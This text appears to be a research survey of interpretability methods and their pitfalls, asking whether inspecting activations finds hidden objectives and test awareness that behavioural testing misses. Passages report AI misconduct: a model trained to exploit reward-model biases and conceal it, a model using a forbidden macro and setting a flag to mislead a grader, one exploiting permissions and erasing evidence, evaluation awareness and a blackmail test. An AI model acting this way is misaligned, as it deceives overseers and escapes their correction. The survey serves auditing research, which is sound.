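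But a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can turn by 37 degrees. Its component perpendicular to the starting direction then has a length of 0.6, and all of that can point towards something the SAE has learned. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the milder version could still learn a lot. The fully frozen directions are a fairer null case, and they did clearly worse than the normal SAE. They explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85%, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74.

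They did match the normal SAE on one measure, how well the best single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### Patches through a dormant pathway

Interventions ought to be safer evidence, since they test a readout's effect instead of its appearance. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that they can also mislead when researchers patch one direction of an activation and leave the rest alone. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that simply returns its input:

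h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The third unit passes information from the input to the output. The first holds a copy of the input that the rest of the network doesn't use. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it weren't.

Suppose the input is 1, so h = (1, 0, 1), and the researcher patches from a run with input 3, where h = (3, 0, 3). Patching along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives

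h_patched = h + (v·h_source − v·h)·v = (1, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 1)

The output is now 2·1 + 1 = 3, as if v carried the input. Yet patching either h1 or h2 alone has no effect. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the unread unit and uses it to activate the dormant one.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 small on sentences about John and Mary. Makelov and colleagues looked for the direction that records which name came first. They searched an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed.

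| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that later layers can read | 13.5% |
| Only the part they cannot read | 0% |

This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on the stream and could hold copies of information that never reach it. A direction trained on the residual stream did much better. It removed 140.7% of the preference, reversing it, and kept nearly all of that effect in the equivalent split.

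*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. It attributes the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The original paper concedes part of this for the three-unit network, where rotating the hidden layer turns the suspicious direction into the one that carries the signal. Whether a direction counts as illusory there depends on the choice of coordinates. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, which makes the distinction harder to dismiss.

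Alternatively, the MLP may actually contain two pathways whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible as a general explanation, because nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a network would need such a pair.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to spot the problem without settling what counts as an illusion. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching separate parts at right angles to one another add up:

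effect of whole ≈ effect of part + effect of rest

Patching part of a state can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. By this approximation, the rest of the GPT-2 MLP would have an effect of about −55%. Parts often have larger effects than the whole. On one benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state.

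DAS is usually trained with a loss that keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting the whole-state effect next to the effect of any trained direction. The successful direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%), so part of its strength may come from the training even if the direction is right. The word directions of the Jacobian lens are less exposed to this problem because nobody trained them to make a particular swap succeed.

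### Several explanations for one behaviour

More than one explanation can pass a well-run test. In the XOR network, h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2. One reader might call it a count of the inputs that are on, so the output is "the count, minus two if both are on". Another might call it "at least one input is on", so the output is "at least one but not both". Both explanations are right for all four input combinations. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied small networks that compute Boolean functions like this one and found that many circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and many algorithms could fit the same circuit.

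Testing more inputs can narrow the choice. If both inputs are 0.5, the network returns 1, as the count predicts, although neither input is fully on. A language model can be tested on far more inputs than a Boolean function, but it also has far more candidate circuits, so results on small networks don't show how serious the problem is in large models.

Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result the same year. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers often use a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. They change one variable, translate back and check whether the network then gives the same output as the algorithm with that change. Sutter and colleagues showed that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm can be matched to any network under fairly mild assumptions.

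The XOR network shows how a map can do the work itself. Add the idle unit h3 = ReLU(x1), which the output ignores, and the four inputs have these hidden states:

| Inputs (x1, x2) | Hidden state (h1, h2, h3) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | 0 |

An unrestricted map can make it look as though this layer stores x1 and x2 as separate variables that the network then compares, even though the network never compares them after this layer. The map can be a table that lists the layer's state for each input. To change x1 from 0 to 1 on the input (0, 1), it looks up the state for (1, 1), and the network returns 0. Every such test succeeds because the map encodes how h1 and h2 depend on the inputs and changes them to match.

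The example depends on every input having its own hidden state. Without h3, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) share the state (1, 0), so no map can recover x1 from that state.

Requiring the map to be linear also prevents the trick. The output is a linear function of the hidden units, so the effects of linear swaps add up. Copying x1 from (0, 1) into (0, 0) should change the output by 0, and copying it from (1, 0) into (0, 1) should change it by −1. These changes must sum to the effect of copying x1 from (1, 0) into (0, 0), but that should be +1, so no linear map can produce all three.

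A linear map isn't a complete safeguard, though. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that a linear map can score higher than the network's own accuracy, perhaps because the map "may also 'learn the task'". Linear maps would also miss anything a network stores nonlinearly. These tests are therefore still usable under the theorem, but a researcher has to justify the limits on the map before the result means much. The theorem doesn't affect explanations that people read directly from the weights, such as the XOR formula.

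### A transcoder that skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders face a similar problem, and here the training objective itself favours the wrong answer. Researchers demonstrated this on a two-layer network whose weights they had set by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with inputs of +1 or −1. The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), k = ReLU(d − c − 1)

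One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and k is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + k − 1)

The true computation therefore has two steps. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly. Four of them each detected one of the input combinations that make the function true, like entries in a table of stored answers. Transcoders trained separately on each layer kept the two steps.

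The one-step version is possible because a single unit can detect a combination of all four inputs. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 only when a and c are +1 and b and d are −1. Adding the three similar units for the other true combinations gives the right answer on all 16 inputs.

It is also cheaper under the sparsity penalty. When the function is true, the two-step account needs three active features, one for each XOR and one for the AND, while the one-step account needs only one. That feature has to write to two layers, but the penalty grows with the length of all its output vectors joined together. Writing a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers costs √9 = 3 units at a given strength, where nine separate features would cost 9. (The actual penalty also levels off for strong features.)

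Two tests can distinguish the real network from the one-step account. In the first, a researcher sets e to 0 between the layers when a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1. The real network's answer changes from 1 to 0, but the one-step account predicts no change. The second test uses an unusual input, a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0. The real network has e = 2 and returns 1, while the four one-step units sum to 0.

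The evidence from language models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, but separate transcoders for each layer did not show this pattern. In Gemma-2-2B, the two types of transcoder gave different explanations of how the model completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, while the other graph included a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs. Weakening that feature and a related one changed "sell" to "selling" in the MIT licence and made words such as "publishing" and "printing" more likely in an invented licence.

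Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so the cross-layer graph could still be the better description of this passage. The Boolean network is also tiny, and a table of stored answers would be far harder to fit into a transcoder for ordinary text. The most direct remedy would be to penalise each layer's output vector separately, but in an informal trial on Qwen 3 this made little difference to the distribution of active features across layers.

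Ameisen and colleagues had already identified the risk in their Copenhagen example. In the graph from separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen activated one for Denmark, and the two kinds then reinforced each other over several layers. The simpler cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement, so it is unfaithful if the reinforcement also occurs in the original model.

### How much each readout accounts for

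A readout can be faithful about the part it describes and still leave out most of the computation. Researchers have published coverage figures for several methods, but the figures measure different things.

| Readout | What the share refers to | Accounted for | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on one layer of Gemma-2-2B | Variance of the activation | 85% | Reconstruction error |
| Cross-layer transcoder on an 18-layer model | Next tokens that stay the same after replacing every MLP | 50% | Changed predictions, and how attention chooses where to look |
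| Attribution graph for one example prompt | Influence on the output that traces back to the prompt | 61% | Influence that starts at error nodes |
| Natural language autoencoder | Variance of the activation's direction | 60–80% | Reconstruction error |
| J-space | Variance of the activation, beyond what random directions explain | At most about 10% | The rest of the activation |
| Steerling's concept module | Contributions to the scores of words | More than 84% | The residual, and all the layers below the module |

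Ranking the methods by these numbers would be a mistake. An activation's variance shows how much it changes from input to input, and the later layers may ignore most of that change. Suppose an activation has two independent entries with variances of 90 and 10, and the output is

y = 1·h1 + 3·h2 + 6·h2 = h1 + 9·h2

The first entry, h1, contributes 1² × 90 = 90 to the output's variance, and the second, h2, contributes 9² × 10 = 810. A readout that recovers only h2 therefore accounts for 10% of the activation's variance but 90% of the output's, and these percentages are reversed for a readout that recovers only h1.

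The J-space can matter even though it accounts for little of the variance. In the swap experiments, swapping the J-space part of a concept changed the answer about twice as often as swapping the remainder, which had most of the variance. A readout that captures a high share of the variance can also be misleading if it misses the part that later layers rely on.

Errors also accumulate across layers. If replacing one MLP preserved the model's prediction 96% of the time, and the errors were independent, replacing 17 would preserve it 0.96¹⁷ of the time, or about 50%. So a figure for one layer can't be compared directly with a figure for a whole network.

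One partial remedy is to measure what each reconstruction does to the model's loss:

share of loss recovered = 1 − (L_readout − L) / (L_zero − L)

L is the normal loss, L_readout is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace it. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 11.0, the reconstruction recovers 97.5% of the gap between L_zero and L. This percentage can overstate the reconstruction's quality, because zeroing an activation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. A rise of 0.2 in the loss could be equivalent to training the model with much less compute.

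Coverage also doesn't measure whether people understand the covered part. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them. Labelling a feature "say 'during'" would therefore overstate what it does, even though the feature counts fully towards coverage. The figures for natural language autoencoders and Steerling have the same weakness, since they also count false sentences and unnamed concepts.

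Tracing more of the influence back to the prompt doesn't necessarily make a readout more faithful. On the example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder traced 61% of the influence back to the prompt, compared with 37% for separate transcoders. But only the cross-layer transcoder skipped a step in the Boolean network.

### Tests for a trustworthy readout

Four kinds of test address most of these failures. They check whether a readout looks different when the network has learned nothing, predicts the results of interventions, holds on inputs that weren't used to find it, and recovers the right answer where researchers already know it. The main methods have mixed records on these tests.

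| Test | Passed | Failed, or passed only in part |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks or labels | Gradient maps, GradCAM, probes with high selectivity | Guided backpropagation on ordinary images, description scores for SAE features |
| Predicted interventions | Many swaps of Jacobian-lens words and transcoder features | Edits to natural language autoencoder texts, attribution graphs over many layers |
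| New inputs | The bracket circuit in a weight-sparse model, Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 | Early probe designs for Gemini on long inputs |
| Known answers | Verbalisers on some secret-keeping models, TopK SAEs with equally common features | Other SAE designs on artificial data, the cross-layer transcoder on the Boolean network |

The first test is the easiest to run. A method can pass it on one measure and fail on another, as SAE features did with entropy and description scores. Korznikov and colleagues didn't run their frozen baselines on transcoders, though they say the same procedure would apply.

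An intervention is a useful test only if the prediction is specific enough to fail. Ameisen and colleagues ranked pairs of features by how strongly one influenced the other in the graph, then switched off the first feature and measured the change in the second. The predicted and measured rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more trustworthy about a single step than about a long chain. Larger dictionaries increased the errors in the size of the effects.

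An explanation of what part of a network does can fail on new inputs. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head because it appeared to attend to the token just before. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label may describe the head well on the original task, but it doesn't describe what the head does in general.

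Known answers are the hardest to obtain. Hand-built networks provide them but are tiny, and artificial data may lack the structure of real activations. Models trained to keep a secret are closer to those used in practice, but they only test whether a readout can find one planted fact, not a whole mechanism.

Published circuits are a convenient but unreliable standard for judging explanations. Haklay and colleagues built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that designs its own experiments, and compared its explanations of six circuits with those of human researchers. The agent seemed competitive, but some of the human explanations turned out to be incomplete, and the model had apparently memorised at least one of the published results. It could also guess others from superficial cues. Agreement with an earlier paper can therefore mean that the agent remembered it, or that both made the same mistake.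 As a partial alternative, Haklay and colleagues propose checking whether components with the same description can replace one another inside the network, which doesn't require a human explanation for comparison.

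## Does inspection find what testing misses?

Inspection would clearly have found what testing misses if someone learned a fact about a model by inspecting its activations, a method that doesn't depend on that inspection confirmed the fact, and testers who spent as much effort on the model's behaviour alone failed to find it. Several published cases meet the first two conditions, but few meet the third because it requires a second investigation that the researchers expect to fail.

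### A model with a planted objective

Researchers can compare inspection with testing through an auditing game, in which they train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. (A reward model stands in for human raters during training.) The model had read invented documents claiming that an Oxford paper had identified 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

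Three of the four teams found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), behavioural attacks and searches of the training data, so their success doesn't show how much inspection contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that automated auditors later succeeded at the same task with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. The SAE may therefore have been an indirect way of searching those documents. That is little help in a real audit, where the revealing data may be very rare or not exist.

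Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences. They trained both only on generic text. Their auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original study. The agent won if it established in its report that the audited model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's explanations of the response, and found the habit described as a known reward-model bias.

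This result comes closest to meeting all three conditions, but the efforts were not necessarily equal, because NLAs take a lot of compute to run. If an audit without an NLA succeeds 3% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent audits succeeds is

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

If an audit with an NLA costs more than about five audits without one, spending the same money on further questioning might work as well, provided someone can tell which report is correct. If the true success rate without an NLA is well below 3%, it would take more than five audits to match one with an NLA.

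The set-up also favoured the NLA. The researchers applied it just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers had extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The verbaliser's own weights already contained knowledge of the invented paper.

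The NLA's benefit depended on what data the agents could search. Agents with access to only the pretraining documents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no benefit. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly looked in data from later stages, and the NLA raised their success rate. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found in any condition. It helped them find the reason behind a habit that questioning had already exposed.

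### Finding the cause of a known fault

Testing and inspection also played these separate roles in audits of models that nobody had deliberately corrupted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or Arabic. The answers showed the fault but not its cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts and found that the NLA's explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, "Russian" appeared in the explanations before the model had read the word "vodka" in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

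The explanations suggested the model was fixated on the idea that the user's real language was not English. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language. They later found such examples.

The training data confirm the hypothesis independently of the NLA, but the case includes no comparison with engineers who had only the transcripts. Once engineers know that a model answers in the wrong language, an obvious step is to search its training data for prompts paired with responses in a different language, and that search would have turned up the same examples. The NLA evidently helped the researchers think of the cause, but they might have found it anyway.

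In another case, inspection helped to choose between two explanations of the same behaviour. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. It could have been planning to deceive the user, or it could have relied on its own calculation. The NLA's explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, and an attribution graph showed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 before it called the tool. Both findings favour the second explanation. A behavioural test could also have supported it, by showing that the model faithfully reported the tool's output on problems too hard for it to solve alone.

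Claims about motives are harder to confirm. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a script after being told not to, and added a variable "No_macro_used" set to "True". The NLA's explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions an early version of the same model that used an exploit to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The explanations described this as an attempt to avoid detection. In both cases the suspicious action is visible without an NLA. The explanation adds a motive, and nobody has measured how often NLAs are wrong about motives.

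Testing can also find the causes of a model's behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated pipeline that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then edits the prompt to find what triggers it. Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. An investigation typically cost one or two dollars and needed no access to activations.

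The researchers then used these experiments to test three inspection tools: NLAs, SAEs and activation oracles (which answer questions about activations). An agent read a transcript and estimated whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The right answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15. Some agents saw only the transcript, and others could also use one of the tools up to five times.

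None of the tools improved the predictions for either model tested. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and it didn't change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for each tool. The agents did use the readouts, some of which led them to the right answer, while others misled them or left out what mattered. The readouts usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but seldom included a statement that one caused the other. The NLA's output included an explicit statement of this kind for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

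This is strong evidence against using these readouts to predict the effect of a prompt edit, especially since several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which developed NLAs. It doesn't cover activation patching or steering, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change the model's activations. It also doesn't contradict the auditing game, because a model trained to hide one fact may represent that fact far more prominently than an ordinary model represents the many small influences on its answers.

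### Whether a model recognises a test

Some models write that they suspect they are being tested, and a tester can read this. In its audits of Opus 4.6, Anthropic also looked for suspicion that the model did not write down.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, used the NLA to explain the activations there, and counted the response as showing awareness if at least one explanation referred to a test. On a test of destructive actions during coding, Anthropic reports signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude.ai. Two of 50 transcripts from the company's internal coding sessions also counted as showing awareness, but both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on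 ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

The measure is sensitive to occasional errors because a single explanation is enough to count a response as aware. If the 50 explanations for each response were independent, a stray reference in about one of every 290 explanations would mark 16% of responses as aware. Random errors can't fully explain the result, though, because the same procedure found little awareness in ordinary use.

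The researchers also steered the model's activations along a direction for "being tested". Steering towards it raised the model's measured awareness of being tested, and steering away lowered it. They then rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell, although several of the differences were within noise. Šekrst and Geld accept that these checks show some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment.

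That is a weaker finding than an explicitly stated belief. On SWE-bench, for instance, the grader counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness. The verbaliser, itself a copy of Opus 4.6, could have recognised the format from the activation even if the audited model had drawn no conclusion from it. The researchers also didn't compare the NLA with asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. They argue that a follow-up question lets the model reason further, and that a deceptive model might lie. Both are good reasons to want another method, but the comparison would show how much the NLA adds.

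The Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say, gave similar readouts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared at intermediate layers during alignment tests. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had previously concealed.

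Removing "fictional" is more informative than a readout alone because it changes what the model does. Without the intervention, the same test would have recorded good behaviour. But the removal may also damage the model's grasp of the scenario, in which case the bad behaviour may not show how the unaltered model would act. Running the unaltered model on a more realistic version of the test could settle this. If it also misbehaved, testing would have confirmed what inspection suggested.

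The lens also showed relevant words in two models that researchers had trained to misbehave: "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code. The researchers knew what behavior they had trained in, which makes it easier to pick such words out of a long list.

### Tests by outsiders and by stronger readers

Anthropic ran most of these studies on its own models with its own tools, but it has also released NLAs for four open models. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), at the universities of Turin and Southern Denmark, applied these NLAs to 12 models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The NLAs had been trained only on the original models, before fine-tuning, yet the secret word appeared in their explanations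 at 14 to 27% of token positions.

To rule out clues in the text, the researchers looked at positions where models with different secrets had received identical text. The explanations named the right model's secret at 12 to 25% of these positions, and another model's secret at no more than 2.8%, so the information came from the activations. This is good independent evidence that NLAs can read a concealed fact. It doesn't show that testing would have missed the secret, because these models give hints, and an investigator could have asked for more hints and guessed the word.

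Bazzani, who did the work on an Anthropic fellowship, and Mossing, who is at Anthropic, directly compared NLA explanations with text. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen answered either from the text itself or from NLA explanations of its own activations at four to eight random positions in the text. It did better with the explanations for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. Its activations evidently held information that was missing from its answers based on the text.

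But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen reading the text. A tester with access to a stronger model may therefore not need the smaller model's activations for questions like these. This helps less with the most capable models, because no stronger model is available to read the text. The comparison also covers only facts that can be inferred from the text, which excludes, for example, a secret word that leaves no trace in the prompt.

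Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether explanations reveal why a model gave a wrong answer. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with the square on a wrong option. If Qwen chose a wrong answer, they removed the mark and checked whether the answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's explanation whether the mark had influenced the model. Neither longer training nor an improved NLA design made the judge noticeably better at this. The reason may be that activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, which would also fit the failed predictions in Karvonen and colleagues' study.

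### Detecting a property known in advance

Linear probes, the simplest tools, have done best when developers already know what they are looking for. In 2025, Google DeepMind found that probes were better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Probes also beat Chalnev's verbaliser at classifying activations.

This kind of task favours probes, which learn from labelled examples. An SAE should have the advantage when nobody has thought of the right label, but it didn't reliably help the agents in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing game, who were given no label. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of a reward-model bias.

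Successful probes also don't show that inspection finds what testing misses, because a separate classifier that reads the request can often detect harmful intent too. The probe's main advantage is that it can check every request with much less computation.

### What a clean audit is worth

Certifying that a model lacks a property is the hardest task for inspection, because a readout can omit something that is there. On a test in which Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA measured less awareness of being tested than the model expressed in writing. The 50 sampled tokens covered only a small part of a long response, and even the explanations of tokens next to the model's written suspicion omitted it.

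Torrielli and colleagues' figures show how easily a sample can miss something. On three of their four datasets, between 1.3% and 30% of positions had an explanation relevant to the threat. At the lowest rate, an auditor who reads 50 random positions misses every relevant one with a probability of

(1 − 0.013)⁵⁰ ≈ 52%

if the positions are independent. Auditors can do much better by choosing positions according to their place in the chat format. On those three datasets, Torrielli and colleagues kept 95.8% of the success rate of a full reading while explaining only 5% of the positions. They had trained their selection method on transcripts in which the threat always occupied a known part of the conversation, however, and a flaw that nobody has thought of has no known place.

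The success rate in the auditing game also suggests that a clean audit is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. If an audit detects 13% of hidden objectives and never raises a false alarm, one clean result lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to only about 8.8%.

A model may also hold information that no verbaliser can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention backdoors, where a secret trigger in the input causes bad behaviour. A model might be unable to describe its trigger even if other inspection methods can detect it. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods for analysing internal mechanisms can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

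### Whether people benefit from seeing the workings

Even an accurate readout is useful only if its reader draws the right conclusions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with simple models that predict apartment prices. Seeing the workings of a model with few inputs helped people predict its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because of information overload. These models were far simpler than a deep network, so overload is at least as likely with an attribution graph or a page of NLA explanations.

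Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built *PatchLens*, a web page that lets the public use interpretability researchers' tools. Users can read a language model's activations with the logit lens and drag an activation from one prompt into another. For example, if a user moves an activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, the model places the Colosseum in Paris. The team randomly assigned 61 people without AI training to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a transformer, and then gave everyone the same test.

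| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt of their own | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

The difference in test scores could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The interval does rule out a substantial advantage for PatchLens on this test. People who used PatchLens experimented more and rated their understanding slightly higher, but they didn't demonstrably learn more. The test covered how language models work in general, and didn't measure whether people could predict a model's answer or catch an error. Both groups also saw some of the model's workings, so the study can't show whether seeing them is better than not seeing them.

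In an earlier workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, nine of the ten who completed the exercise found something potentially interesting with the logit lens. One of them, looking for gender stereotypes, ended a series of word pairs with "pilot" and saw "steward" at intermediate layers before the model gave a different final answer, but wasn't sure how to draw firm conclusions about the model from this. Lincroft and colleagues also cite studies of saliency maps and similar tools in which users treated highlighted regions as causes when the model didn't rely on them, and machine learning practitioners trusted the results more than the methods justified.

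Language-model agents do much of the reading in the newer audits. They can read far more text than a person can, but they may reach the right answer from memory. Haklay and colleagues found that one agent appeared to have memorised a published circuit. The original auditing game is still the best evidence that skilled people can use these tools, but the three teams that won it could also search the training data.
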